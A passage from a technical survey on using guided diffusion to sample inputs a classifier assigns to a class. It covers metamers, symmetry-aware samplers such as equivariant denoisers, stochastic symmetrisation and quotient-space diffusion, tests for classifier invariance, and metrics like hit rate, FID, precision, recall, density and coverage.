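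Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional metamers as closer to human perception, but tested them with other networks and image-quality measures, not with people. The improvement may also come from leaving the optimiser less freedom, because an image must now lie close to a fiber of every network, and the intersection of several fibers is smaller than any one of them. Intermediate layers can already be restrictive, since the third stage of ResNet-50 outputs 200,704 numbers for an image made of 150,528. Matching several such layers may therefore come close to reconstructing the original.

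#### Searching without gradients

Metamers are optimized to match a reference image in one layer, but not to look different from it. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduces Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that maximizes the distance from the reference image in pixels or in an earlier layer (stretch) while keeping the activation of one chosen unit close to its original value (squeeze).

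The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which proposes variations, measures the responses and keeps the best compromises between the goals. Because it does not need the network's gradients, it could also be used with recordings from biological neurons. A pretrained generator turns codes of 4,096 numbers into images and acts as the prior.

The kind of variation depended on where the stretching was applied. For class units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, stretching in pixel space mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

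These images are only loosely invariant. With stretching in pixel space, the chosen unit's activation was on average 34% lower than for an image optimised to excite it. The method also fixes only one logit, so another can exceed it and change the predicted class.

Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort images, produced this way from natural photographs, into 12 classes. People recognised the images for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than those for an ordinary one. The gap narrowed as the stretching moved to deeper layers, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. The images for both networks came from the same generator, so the prior alone cannot explain the opposite trends.

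## Using the symmetries of the data and the classifier

Symmetries are simple to describe, unlike most changes that leave a classifier's output the same, including those in its null space. The output of a tissue classifier may not depend on the slide's orientation, and the output of a molecule classifier may not depend on the order in which a file lists the atoms. When an investigator knows of such a symmetry, one sample can represent all its transformed versions, so the sampler doesn't need to find each one separately. However, building a symmetry into the sampler can hide the fact that the classifier lacks it.

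### Groups, orbits and invariance

A set of transformations is a group if it contains the transformation that changes nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group, $C_4$. Adding reflections gives a group of eight, $D_4$. Rotations of at most 30° do not form a group, because two rotations of 20° make one of 40°.

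A group action specifies what each member $g$ of the group does to an input $x$, and $g\cdot x$ denotes the result. For example, a quarter turn of a square image moves the pixel values to new positions. For a graph, which consists of nodes and the links between them, the natural group is the set of relabellings of its nodes. A computer can store the links in a matrix $A$, with $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked and $0$ otherwise. Renumbering the nodes with a permutation matrix $P$ turns $A$ into $PAP^\top$, which describes the same graph.

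The orbit of $x$ is the set of inputs that the group can turn $x$ into. Under $C_4$, most images have an orbit of four images, but a plus sign centred in the frame has an orbit of one. A chain of three nodes can be relabelled in six ways, but its orbit contains three matrices, one for each choice of the middle node.

A function $f$ is invariant if $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$ for every $g$ and $x$, and equivariant if $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$. A network that predicts whether a molecule is toxic should be invariant to renumbering its atoms. A network that labels each atom separately should be equivariant, so that the labels move with the atoms. A denoiser for images without a preferred orientation should also be equivariant, because rotating the noisy image should rotate the denoised image in the same way.

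### Class regions made of whole orbits

Suppose the subject classifier gives $x$ and $g\cdot x$ the same label for every $x$ and $g$. Then each class region $R_c$ contains the whole orbit of each of its points, so it is a union of orbits. Conversely, if every class region is a union of orbits, the label is constant on each orbit. By the same argument, the fibers of an invariant feature vector are unions of orbits.

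If the prior gives every member of an orbit the same density, equal labels are enough to make the cut-off prior symmetric, but the posterior, $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$, also requires equal probabilities. The posterior then divides an orbit's samples among its members in proportion to $p(c\mid g\cdot x)$. For example, if an image's four orientations have probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, they receive 45%, 15%, 10% and 30% of that orbit's samples. The prior is the same for all four, so the difference comes entirely from the classifier, whose contribution is rarely this easy to separate from the prior's.

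### When guided samples respect a symmetry

Brehmer, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *EDGI*, give conditions under which guided diffusion samples follow an invariant distribution, meaning that $x$ and $g\cdot x$ are equally likely. The starting noise must be invariant, the denoiser equivariant and the guide invariant. Each transformation must also act as an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves lengths and satisfies $Q^\top Q=I$. Quarter turns, mirror images and relabellings qualify because they only rearrange numbers. Let $h(x,t)$ be the guide, for example the log probability of the class multiplied by the guidance scale. The proof goes as follows:

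1. The density of the Gaussian starting noise $x_T$ depends only on its length, which $Q$ preserves. So $Qx_T$ has the same distribution as $x_T$.
2. If the prior is invariant, the density $p_t$ of noisy images is too, because noising shrinks the image, which $Q$ does not affect, and adds invariant noise. Differentiating $\log p_t(Qx)=\log p_t(x)$ gives $Q^\top s(Qx,t)=s(x,t)$. Multiplying by $Q$ gives $s(Qx,t)=Q\,s(x,t)$, so the exact score is equivariant.
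3. The same differentiation applied to $h(Qx,t)=h(x,t)$ gives $\nabla h(Qx,t)=Q\,\nabla h(x,t)$.
4. A guided step has the form $x_{t-1}=m(x_t)+\sigma_t z$, where $m$ adds up multiples of the image, the score and the guide's gradient. All three turn with the image, so $m(Qx_t)=Q\,m(x_t)$. A step from $Qx_t$ therefore gives $Q\,m(x_t)+\sigma_t z$. As $z$ and $Qz$ have the same distribution, this has the distribution of $Qx_{t-1}$.
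5. If $x_t$ and $Qx_t$ have the same distribution, step 4 shows that $x_{t-1}$ and $Qx_{t-1}$ do as well. Step 1 starts the chain at $t=T$, and repeating the argument carries it to $t=0$.

Step 2 applies only to the exact score, so a trained network has to be made equivariant or checked for equivariance. Step 4 assumes the same noise variance for every pixel. If the diffusion model predicts a variance for each pixel, those predictions have to rotate with the image.

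Plug-in guidance also meets the conditions. It uses $h(x_t)=\log p(c\mid\hat x_0(x_t))$, where Tweedie's estimate $\hat x_0$ is a weighted sum of the noisy image and the score. With an equivariant score, $\hat x_0(Qx_t)=Q\,\hat x_0(x_t)$, and an invariant classifier then gives

$$h(Qx_t)=\log p(c\mid Q\,\hat x_0(x_t))=\log p(c\mid\hat x_0(x_t))=h(x_t)$$

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the symmetry for the same reason, because a trajectory and its rotated copy earn the same weights.

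The samples can be symmetric even if the guide is inaccurate. Plug-in guidance is overconfident at high noise, and sampling with a large guidance scale does not produce the sharpened posterior, but both errors affect every orientation equally. Symmetric samples are therefore not evidence that the sampler has reached its target distribution.

EDGI is an equivariant planner for robots, and its experiments do not involve image classifiers. After training on navigation tasks with goals in only some directions, EDGI scored 83.3 on goals in all directions, while an ordinary diffusion planner trained on the same tasks scored 5.6. This supports using equivariant denoisers. In some of the block-stacking tasks, the guide was meant to break the symmetry, since a robot told to stack blocks in a given order cannot treat them as interchangeable.

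### How the assumptions fail

If a guide scores one orientation higher than others, more of the samples will have that orientation. Brehmer and colleagues give the example $h(x)=-\|x-x_0\|^2$, which pulls every sample towards the fixed point $x_0$. A digit classifier trained only on upright digits has a similar effect. This failure is useful for studying the classifier, because if the starting noise and the denoiser are exactly symmetric, an uneven count of orientations among many samples can only come from the classifier.

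The proof fails for rescaling at two steps. Doubling every pixel value turns noise of variance 1 into noise of variance 4, and if $h(2x)=h(x)$, the gradient at $2x$ is half the gradient at $x$, whereas equivariance requires it to be double. *Structure Preserving Diffusion Models* (Lu, Szabados and Yu, 2024) shows that no prior even has this symmetry. For a single positive number, invariance under doubling would give the intervals from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on the same probability, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities cannot add up to one. A classifier can still be invariant to the overall brightness scale, although no realistic prior is.

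On a square grid of pixels, the proof covers only quarter turns and mirror images exactly. Other rotations can lose part of the image. For example, a 45° turn pushes about 17% of a square image out of the frame, and turning it back does not restore the lost corners. The operation therefore has no inverse, so these rotations do not form a group on the stored images. Interpolation also makes the rotated noise smoother than the noise the denoiser was trained on. A new pixel halfway between four old ones takes their average, which reduces the variance of independent noise to a quarter. A wide blank border prevents the cropping but not the smoothing.

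### The digits 6 and 9

A half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, so a classifier that is exactly invariant under half-turns must give both the same label. If the ten digits are equally common and every 9 is an upside-down 6, the classifier gets at least 10% of digits wrong. The error can be lower on real handwriting, since many people write a 9 with a straight stem, but the classifier can only use such differences in shape to tell a 6 from a 9.

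The merger's effect on the samples depends on the target distribution. Suppose the classifier gives 6 and 9 a probability of about 0.5 each for any image shaped like either digit. Posterior samples for the label 6 are then half sixes and half nines. With the cut-off prior, the result depends on which logit is larger. If the logit for 6 is always slightly larger, the region for 6 contains both shapes and the region for 9 contains neither.

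Even invariance under small tilts is too much to require for every image. If no tilt of up to 30° changes the classifier's prediction on any image, then a half-turn doesn't either, because six 30° tilts make a half-turn. A classifier that separates 6 from 9 must therefore change its prediction at some point as a 6 is rotated into a 9. Its invariance to small tilts can only hold near upright digits and must fail for some sideways ones. Rotating a single 6 through 180° and plotting the probabilities of 6 and 9 shows where this happens, without a generator.

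We face a similar choice with the prior. A rotation-symmetric prior includes upside-down nines, which a classifier for upright digits will label 6. These images belong to the class region, but they rarely appear in the mail. For finding realistic inputs that get the label, a prior trained on upright digits is better, even though the symmetry proof does not apply to it.

### Equivariant denoisers

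Lu and colleagues compare three ways to make a denoiser respect a finite group. One ties the weights within each convolution filter so that the filter looks the same after a quarter turn or reflection, which makes the whole network equivariant. Another leaves the network alone and averages its outputs over the group:

$$\tilde s(x,t)=\frac1{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}\cdot s(g\cdot x,t)$$

To check that this is equivariant, we replace $x$ with $k\cdot x$ and write $g'=gk$. Then $g^{-1}=k\,g'^{-1}$, so $k$ factors out of the sum, and $g'$ still runs through the whole group. The third way adds a training penalty on the difference between $s(g\cdot x,t)$ and $g\cdot s(x,t)$. This encourages equivariance but does not guarantee it.

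The table gives results for MNIST digits under quarter turns and for microscope images of cancer tissue under quarter turns and reflections. The last column compares transforming a degraded digit before restoring it with transforming it afterwards. It gives the largest difference in any pixel, averaged over 16 digits.

| Denoiser | FID, digits | FID, tissue | Largest pixel difference, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
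| Ordinary, trained on randomly transformed images | 2.81 | 7.88 | 0.2997 |
| Tied weights | 3.50 | 12.75 | 0.0004 |
| Averaged outputs | 2.82 | 7.84 | 0.0002 |
| Training penalty | 2.75 | 6.66 | 0.1806 |
| Training penalty and averaged outputs | 2.64 | 6.64 | 0.0002 |

Averaging over quarter turns takes four runs of the denoiser per step, or eight if reflections are included. Tying the weights takes only one run but gave much worse tissue images, probably because the constraint makes the network less flexible and harder to train.

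The ordinary denoiser also did well when Lu and colleagues transformed each model's full set of samples and computed the FID between differently transformed copies. The largest FID for digits was 2.21 for the ordinary model and between 2.07 and 2.20 for the models with a guarantee. Training on randomly transformed images therefore seems to be enough for counting how often each orientation occurs. The guarantee matters more for comparing a sample with its exact rotated counterpart, which also requires rotating any fresh noise in the sampler along with the image.

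Averaging the subject classifier's outputs over the group as well would make the guide invariant, but it would also change the classifier being studied. The samples would then be inputs that the averaged classifier assigns to the chosen class, and the original classifier might not.

An equivariant denoiser also changes which images the prior contains. *Representation Gap* (Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, an equivariant diffusion model that minimises its training loss generates exactly the orbits of its training images. Without the symmetry constraint, a model that minimises the loss reproduces only the training images. Practical models don't reach the minimum, so they generate images outside both sets. We should still expect a rotation-equivariant denoiser trained on upright digits to generate sideways and upside-down ones.

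Using an equivariant model helps to cover the data when they really are symmetric. Perera and colleagues measured the average squared distance from points on a rotationally symmetric surface to the nearest point that a model can generate. With $n$ training points, this average fell in proportion to $1/n$ for an ordinary model and $1/n^2$ for an equivariant one.

### Transforming at random

The way to get invariant samples with the least computation is to apply a randomly chosen member of the group to each finished sample. Every orientation then becomes equally likely, no matter how biased the sampler was. If the target distribution $p$ is invariant, this cannot increase the KL divergence from it. The randomised distribution $\bar q$ is an average of transformed copies of the sampler's distribution $q$, and each copy has the same KL divergence from $p$ as $q$ does. Because the KL divergence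 is convex, $\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)\le\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$.

If the classifier is not invariant, the same operation can move samples out of the class region. It would also turn the 45%, 15%, 10% and 30% in the earlier example into 25% each, which would remove the classifier's preference from the data.

Zhang, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues (2024), in *SYMDIFF*, randomise every denoising step instead. Their method, stochastic symmetrisation, makes an arbitrary denoising step equivariant on average:

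1. Draw a transformation $g$ at random.
2. Apply $g^{-1}$ to the noisy input $x_t$.
3. Take an ordinary denoising step.
4. Apply $g$ to the result.

The proof assumes that $g$ is drawn uniformly. If the input is $k\cdot x_t$, we can write $g=kg'$, where $g'$ is also uniform. The denoising step then receives $g'^{-1}\cdot x_t$, and the output is $k\cdot(g'\cdot y)$, where $y$ is the denoised result. This has the same distribution as the output for $x_t$, transformed by $k$. Zhang and colleagues also train a small network to choose better transformations, wrapped in a uniform random rotation so that the guarantee still holds. Unlike averaging over the group, the method runs the denoiser only once per step.

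They tested it on QM9, a collection of small molecules. The share of generated molecules in which every atom had a chemically valid number of bonds was as follows:

| Model | Stable molecules |
|---|---|
| Equivariant graph network | 82.0% |
| The same, enlarged to 12.4 million parameters | 85.7% |
| Transformer, no symmetry | 81.0% |
| Transformer trained on randomly rotated molecules | 85.9% |
| Transformer, uniform random rotation at each step | 85.5% |
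| Transformer, learned random rotation at each step | 87.5% |

The gain here came from the learned rotations, not the guarantee, since uniform rotation at each step did no better than training on rotated data. Although the full model had about six times as many parameters as the standard equivariant network, it generated a molecule in 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.27 seconds for that network.

Zhang and colleagues did not add a classifier, and the effect of adding one would depend on where it went. If random rotation is applied only around the denoiser and the classifier's gradient is added separately, the classifier can still favour an orientation. When the rotation is applied around the whole guided step, the classifier receives a randomly rotated image each time, so the distribution of samples is symmetric even if the classifier isn't.

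### Moving only between orbits

An equivariant diffusion model still rotates samples as it generates them. *Quotient-Space Diffusion Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this rotation. In the quotient space, each orbit is a single point, and the sampler moves only in directions that lead from one orbit to another.

Points in a plane with rotational symmetry make the simplest case. The orbits are circles around the origin, so only the distance $r$ from the origin matters. The method keeps the radial part of each denoising step and deletes the sideways part. Simply deleting the sideways noise would give the wrong distribution, however. A random sideways step of length $\delta$ increases the distance from $r$ to $\sqrt{r^2+\delta^2}\approx r+\delta^2/2r$. At $r=1$, a sideways step of 0.1 adds 0.005. The sampler has to replace this drift with a small outward push. In general the push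 points towards larger orbits. (The paper's main theorem gives the term this sign, but its equation for the sampler prints the opposite one.)

For molecules, the method removes whole-body shifts and rotations from each step, leaving only changes of shape. Training is easier because the sampler discards any rotation in the denoiser's prediction, so the denoiser can predict the molecule in any orientation. Other methods that try to allow this can distort the samples. AlphaFold 3, for example, rotates each training target to match the network's output. Xu and colleagues explain the problem with a two-atom molecule. The correct Tweedie's estimate averages over many orientations, so its bond is too short. Averaging aligned molecules gives the right bond length, but the standard sampler needs the shorter bond. Plug-in guidance has the opposite problem, because it gives the classifier a molecule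 with a shortened bond that no real molecule has.

On GEOM-DRUGS, a collection of drug-like molecules, the shapes Xu and colleagues generated covered 78.5% of the reference shapes. Coverage was 74.9% in their own run of the standard method and 71.7% with AlphaFold 3's alignment. But the published figure for the standard method is 78.2%, so the gain may largely reflect a weak rerun. For proteins, they report that a model with 60 million parameters outperformed one with 200 million.

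The method is less useful for images. Quarter turns and reflections form finite orbits, which have no direction of motion to remove, and rotations by arbitrary angles are not exact on a pixel grid. For classifiers of molecules or other sets of points, the method should combine well with guidance. An invariant classifier's output is constant along an orbit, so its gradient is already perpendicular to the orbit and the deletion leaves it unchanged. If the classifier is not invariant, the deletion removes exactly the part of the gradient that would have shown which orientations the classifier scores higher.

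### Penalising asymmetry during guidance

Tolooshams, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2025), in *EquiReg*, use symmetry to keep samples realistic. They start from the observation that many trained networks are roughly equivariant on ordinary data and become less so on unusual inputs. The size of the violation can therefore serve as a warning that guidance has pushed an image away from the data. At each denoising step, the method subtracts the gradient of

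$$R(x_t)=\bigl\|g\cdot f(\hat x_0(x_t))-f(g\cdot\hat x_0(x_t))\bigr\|^2$$

where $f$ is an auxiliary network, such as the encoder of an image autoencoder, and $g$ is a reflection or quarter turn. An exactly equivariant $f$ would be useless here, because $R$ would be zero for every image.

When Tolooshams and colleagues added the penalty to DPS for sharpening low-resolution faces, FID fell from 125.4 to 51.0. In a separate timing test, the penalty raised the time per image from 46.2 to 51.1 seconds, or to 46.9 when applied at every tenth step. Results were less consistent for restoration methods that work in a compressed space, and one method's FID on motion-blurred faces rose from 84.6 to 99.1.

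For sampling from a class region, the penalty would act as an extra realism term and so change the target distribution. The auxiliary network should not be the subject classifier, because the penalty would then steer samples towards inputs on which the classifier behaves symmetrically and away from those where it fails.

The table summarises what each approach offers and where researchers have tried it.

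| Approach | Effect on the samples | Extra cost per sample | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant denoiser | Invariant if the guide is | None with tied weights; 4 or 8 denoiser runs per step with averaging | Digits, tissue images, robot plans |
| Random transformation of finished samples | Always invariant | Almost none | Follows directly from the definition of a group |
| Stochastic symmetrisation | Invariant if the guide is | One small extra network, or none | Molecules |
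| Quotient-space diffusion | Same distribution as an equivariant model, with less motion | A projection at each step | Molecules and proteins |
| Equivariance penalty | More realistic; no guarantee of symmetry | About 2–11% more time | Image restoration, physics equations, a few text-guided images |

None of these experiments guided an image generator with a trained image classifier. EDGI came closest, using a learned reward model for guidance.

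### Checking a classifier for a known symmetry

Before relying on a symmetry, one can test whether the subject classifier has it:

1. Draw inputs from the prior, and also from the guided sampler.
2. Apply every transformation in the group, or a fine grid of them if the group is continuous.
3. Record the labels and logits.
4. Report the share of orbits on which the label never changes, and how far the differences between logits vary.

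If 300 independently drawn orbits all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of orbits would fail. This bound applies only to the kind of input tested. Tolooshams and colleagues found that the equivariance error of several pretrained networks, including a ResNet-50, grew as they added noise to the images. A classifier may therefore be nearly invariant on clean photographs but not on the blurred estimates it receives early in plug-in guidance, when the layout of the image takes shape.

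For continuous transformations, a derivative can replace the grid. Shaw, Kunapuli and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Group Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Vector Fields*, describe a symmetry by a vector field $X$, which gives the direction in which each input starts to move. This field is the infinitesimal generator of the transformation. A smooth function $f$ is invariant exactly when its derivative along the field is zero everywhere:

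$$X(f)=\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=0$$

Rotation of the plane is generated by the vector field $(-y,x)$. The function $f=x^2+y^2$ is invariant under rotation because its derivative along this field is $-2xy+2xy=0$. The derivative of $f=xy$ is $x^2-y^2$, so that function is not invariant. For an image classifier, the vector field is the rate at which each pixel changes as the image begins to rotate, and the derivative is the dot product of this field with the classifier's gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute.

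The test should use differences between logits, because a confident classifier's probabilities barely change and every transformation would look like a symmetry. The test also has to hold along the whole orbit, because an upright 6 may well pass even though an upside-down one gets another label.

### Searching for unknown symmetries

The same condition can be used to find symmetries that nobody specified, but it has too many solutions. At any image, most of the directions that leave the logits unchanged only add static. Even a meaningful solution is not unique, because multiplying its vector field by any function gives another field along which the logits' derivative is zero. The symmetries that a method discovers therefore depend heavily on the kinds of motion it allows.

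Ko, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Learning Infinitesimal Generators of Continuous Symmetries from Data*, consider only transformations that move points within the image plane. A small network assigns a velocity to each point, and following these velocities for a short time warps the image smoothly. The network is trained to keep a pretrained classifier's features similar before and after the warp. Two further training terms keep the learned velocity fields smooth and different from one another, since a field that moved nothing would otherwise score perfectly.

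On CIFAR-10, one of the learned fields was close to a rotation, although rotations are not built into the method. Ko and colleagues present this as a symmetry of the image data. But the score comes from a network's features, so the experiment shows what the network ignores at least as directly as it shows a symmetry of the data, which makes the method well suited to studying a classifier. One weakness is that cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vector. A warp that halves every feature would count as a perfect symmetry even though it changes the classifier's confidence.

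The level-set method in *Symmetry Discovery Beyond Affine Transformations* (Shaw, Magner and Moon, 2024) fits polynomials that equal zero on the data, then solves for vector fields along which those polynomials do not change. For data on the surface $x^2+y^2-z=0$, one solution is $(-y,x,0)$, which generates rotations about the $z$-axis. For a classifier, the class probability can replace the polynomial, and each level set is then a set of inputs with the same class probability. The method finds symmetries beyond rotations, shifts and stretches, and it did better than LieGAN, a method based on adversarial training, when data were scarce.

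This approach suits tables with a few columns better than images. A vector field whose components are linear in 784 pixels already has 614,656 coefficients, and a quadratic one adds about 241 million. The 2025 paper extends the approach to functions computed by neural networks and narrows the search to isometries, which preserve distances. This restriction happens to suit guided diffusion, because under Euclidean distance the isometries that fix the origin are the orthogonal transformations that the symmetry proof requires.

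### Sampling the transformations themselves

A diffusion process can also run over transformations instead of images. In *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) start with an image distorted by an unknown transformation and sample transformations that could undo it. Their method, Transformation-Inverting Energy Diffusion (TIED), needs an energy $E$ that is low for images resembling the training data. This energy can be computed from the classifier's logits $a_j(x)$, as $E(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{a_j(x)}$, or from a variational autoencoder trained on undistorted images.

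The energy changes erratically as the image turns, so an ordinary gradient search gets stuck. TIED smooths it by adding noise to the transformation:

1. Start from a random transformation.
2. Draw a few random perturbations of it, usually ten or fewer, with a size set by the noise level.
3. Compute the energy of the image under each perturbed transformation, average $e^{-E}$ over them, and find the gradient of the logarithm of the average.
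4. Move the transformation along this gradient and add a small random transformation.
5. Lower the noise level and repeat from step 2.

Each update multiplies one transformation by another, so the result is always a transformed version of the original image. An affine transformation (a shift combined with any rotation, stretch or shear) has only six adjustable numbers, so it cannot add the faint noise that misleads pixel-based guidance.

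Kim and colleagues tested TIED with a ResNet-18 that classified ordinary MNIST digits with 99.35% accuracy. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on transformed digits, before and after applying three methods meant to undo the transformation. LieLAC is a gradient-based optimiser, and Langevin sampling adds noise to gradient steps.

| Method | Affine, classifier energy | Affine, autoencoder energy | Perspective, classifier energy | Perspective, autoencoder energy |
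|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.5% | 55.5% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Langevin sampling | 54.0% | 74.7% | 88.3% | 93.8% |
| LieLAC | 73.8% | 94.4% | 85.9% | 97.4% |
| TIED | 82.6% | 97.0% | 89.8% | 97.4% |

The first row tests the network's symmetry directly, and the network clearly fails for affine transformations. The sampler and classifier are the same for both energies, but TIED recovers much less accuracy when the energy comes from the classifier's own logits, so the classifier must often produce strong logits for digits in the wrong pose. Because the final predictions use the lowest-energy transformation among several samples, they test TIED more as an optimiser than as a sampler. The near-invariance is a property of the whole corrected system, which is a new classifier, and not of the ResNet-18 inside it.

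TIED could be adapted to study a class region by replacing the energy with $-\log p(c\mid g\cdot x)$. It would then sample the versions of a single image that the classifier assigns to the class, such as the rotations of a 6 that the classifier labels 9. One can evaluate all four quarter turns directly, but affine transformations have six continuous parameters, which are too many for a fine grid. Infinitely many affine transformations also push the digit out of the frame, and the classifier still gives the blank image some probability of being a 9, so nearly all the samples could be blank without a prior that limits the transformations.

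## Measuring the quality and diversity of the samples

An evaluation needs at least four separate measurements, because a sampler can do well on some and badly on others. A sampler that returned the same convincing photograph 1,000 times would have a perfect success rate and realistic output, but it would reveal almost nothing about the class region. One that returned 1,000 different images of static could have the same success rate and far more variety, but its output would not be realistic.

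| Question | Usual statistic | What a poor value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Does the subject classifier give the label? | Hit rate | The sampler missed, or the target includes inputs outside the class region |
| Do other classifiers or people agree? | Agreement rate | The subject classifier is wrong, the judge is wrong, or the sampler exploited the subject classifier |
| Are the samples realistic? | FID, precision, density | Guidance pushed the images away from the prior |
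| Do the samples cover the target? | FID, recall, coverage, Vendi score | The sampler repeats itself or produces only typical members |

### The hit rate

The hit rate, which Suhail and colleagues call inversion accuracy, is the share of samples to which the subject classifier gives the chosen label:

$$\hat h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb 1[\text{label}(x_i)=c]$$

If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance that 100 independent samples all hit is $(1-m)^{100}$, which is 37% for a miss rate of 1% and 4.8% for a miss rate of 3%. At 95% confidence, 100 hits in a row therefore rule out only miss rates above about 3%. For $n$ samples without a miss, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so it takes about 3,000 to show that fewer than one in 1,000 would miss.

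Whether a miss is an error depends on the target distribution. In the two-Gaussian example, 2.3% of samples from the posterior get the other label, so an exact posterior sampler has a 10% chance of producing 100 hits in a row. We can't tell from such a run whether the sampler follows the posterior or the cut-off prior.

Calculating the hit rate after discarding the misses is also meaningless, because the result is always 100%. The calculation should use the saved image files, since rounding pixel values to integers or compressing the file can remove the faint patterns that produced the label.

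### Agreement with other classifiers and people

A second classifier, the judge, can label the samples that the subject classifier assigns to the chosen class. Investigators often want inputs that the subject classifier mislabels, and an accurate judge should label those differently, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that sampling failed. When Booth and colleagues left the digit 1 out of their prior, every confident "1" from the subject classifier was an error, and a perfect judge would have labeled none of those samples "1".

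For the cut-off prior, one can estimate the correct agreement rate without a guided sampler by drawing images from the prior, keeping those that the subject classifier labels $c$, and measuring how often the judge agrees. Suppose this rate is 92%. If the judge also agrees on 92% of the guided samples, the sampler reproduces the normal rate of disagreement. A rate of 99% suggests that the sampler avoids borderline and mislabelled images. A rate of 60% means either that it produces too many images that the subject classifier mislabels or that it adds patterns that only this classifier responds to.

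Slightly blurring the samples helps distinguish between these last two explanations. If the subject classifier's label disappears while the picture looks the same, the label probably depended on a faint pattern. If the label remains, the samples should be mixed with real photographs and shown to people who don't know where each image came from and can answer "neither". Judges trained on the same data as the subject classifier may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from people or a differently trained network.

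Automatic image-quality scores are a poor substitute for human judgment of these samples. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared such scores with human ratings of images altered to fool classifiers, and no score tracked the ratings reliably across all six kinds of attack.

### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which appeared in earlier sections without its formula, compares features from Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. It fits one Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, then computes

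$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Bigr)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of each set. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID can be zero for two different distributions. In the two-Gaussian example, the prior has mean 0 and variance 5. If we use the input itself as the feature, a generator that draws from $N(0,5)$ gets a perfect FID of 0, although it produces values near zero, in the gap between the two peaks, about 3.3 times as often as the prior does.

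The choice of real images matters just as much. The sampler should match images that the subject classifier assigns to the class, but people often compute FID against images that have the dataset's label for it. In the same example, the worse classifier has its boundary at 1. A perfect sampler for its cut-off prior has a distance of about 0.12 from the true class, whereas a sampler that ignores the classifier and draws from the true class has a distance of 0. The usual comparison would therefore favour the second sampler, even though it contains no information about the classifier.

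FID is also unsuitable for small sets because it uses the covariance matrix of 2,048 Inception-V3 features, and 100 images give a matrix of rank 99 at most. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) warns that FID values vary between software libraries and even between versions of one library. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises two further problems: FID underrates diffusion models on faces compared with human judgement, and it is sensitive to how closely the mix of ImageNet classes in the generated images matches the mix in the real images.

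*CADMA* (2026) points out that a single distance also cannot separate fidelity from diversity. Fidelity in this literature means realism, not closeness to a fiber. A high FID may mean that the images are unrealistic, that some kinds of image are missing, or both.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Four other metrics try to separate realism from coverage by looking at nearest neighbours. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the features of the reference images and $y_1,\dots,y_M$ those of the generated images. Draw a ball $B(x_i)$ around each reference point, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference points. Draw the balls $B(y_j)$ in the same way among the generated points. Then

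$$\text{precision}=\frac1M\sum_j\mathbb 1\Bigl[y_j\in\bigcup_i B(x_i)\Bigr],\qquad \text{recall}=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb 1\Bigl[x_i\in\bigcup_j B(y_j)\Bigr]$$

$$\text{density}=\frac1{kM}\sum_j\sum_i\mathbb 1[y_j\in B(x_i)],\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb 1\bigl[\text{some } y_j\in B(x_i)\bigr]$$

Precision is the share of generated images that fall in at least one reference ball. Density counts how many reference balls each generated image falls in, so images in crowded regions score higher. Recall is the share of reference images that fall in a generated ball, and coverage is the share of reference balls that contain a generated image.

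Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, introduced density and coverage to fix faults in precision and recall. Precision and recall draw a ball around each image that extends to its near neighbours, so an unusual image gets a very large ball. One odd reference image can therefore make many poor samples count as precise, and a few odd samples can raise recall by appearing to cover much of the reference set. When the researchers added unusual generated images to a set of faces and a set of bedrooms, recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

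For two sets drawn from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, a good metric should be close to 1. Precision and recall were 0.68 and 0.67, while density and coverage were 1.06 and 0.97. When a generator gradually shifted its output from ten clusters towards one, coverage fell steadily, but recall did not fall until 90% of the samples came from that cluster.

Coverage has a drawback for studies with few samples, because its expected value depends on the size of each set. For a perfect sampler, Naeem and colleagues derive

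$$\mathbb E[\text{coverage}]=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{N-i}{M+N-i}$$

With $k=5$, a perfect sampler has an expected coverage of 97% when each set has 100 images, but only about 5% when there are 100 samples and 10,000 reference images. A coverage figure therefore can't be interpreted without $k$ and the sizes of both sets.

Coverage can also miss changes in diversity. In a test from *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 1 as the generated distribution widened, then fell to 0 once that distribution became wider than the real one.

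#### Problems in many dimensions

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple tests with known answers on six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics. Every metric failed many of the tests. Density, whose ideal value is about 1, reached about 200 in some high-dimensional cases where the distributions differed. They conclude that the metrics can show how one generator compares with another, but not whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

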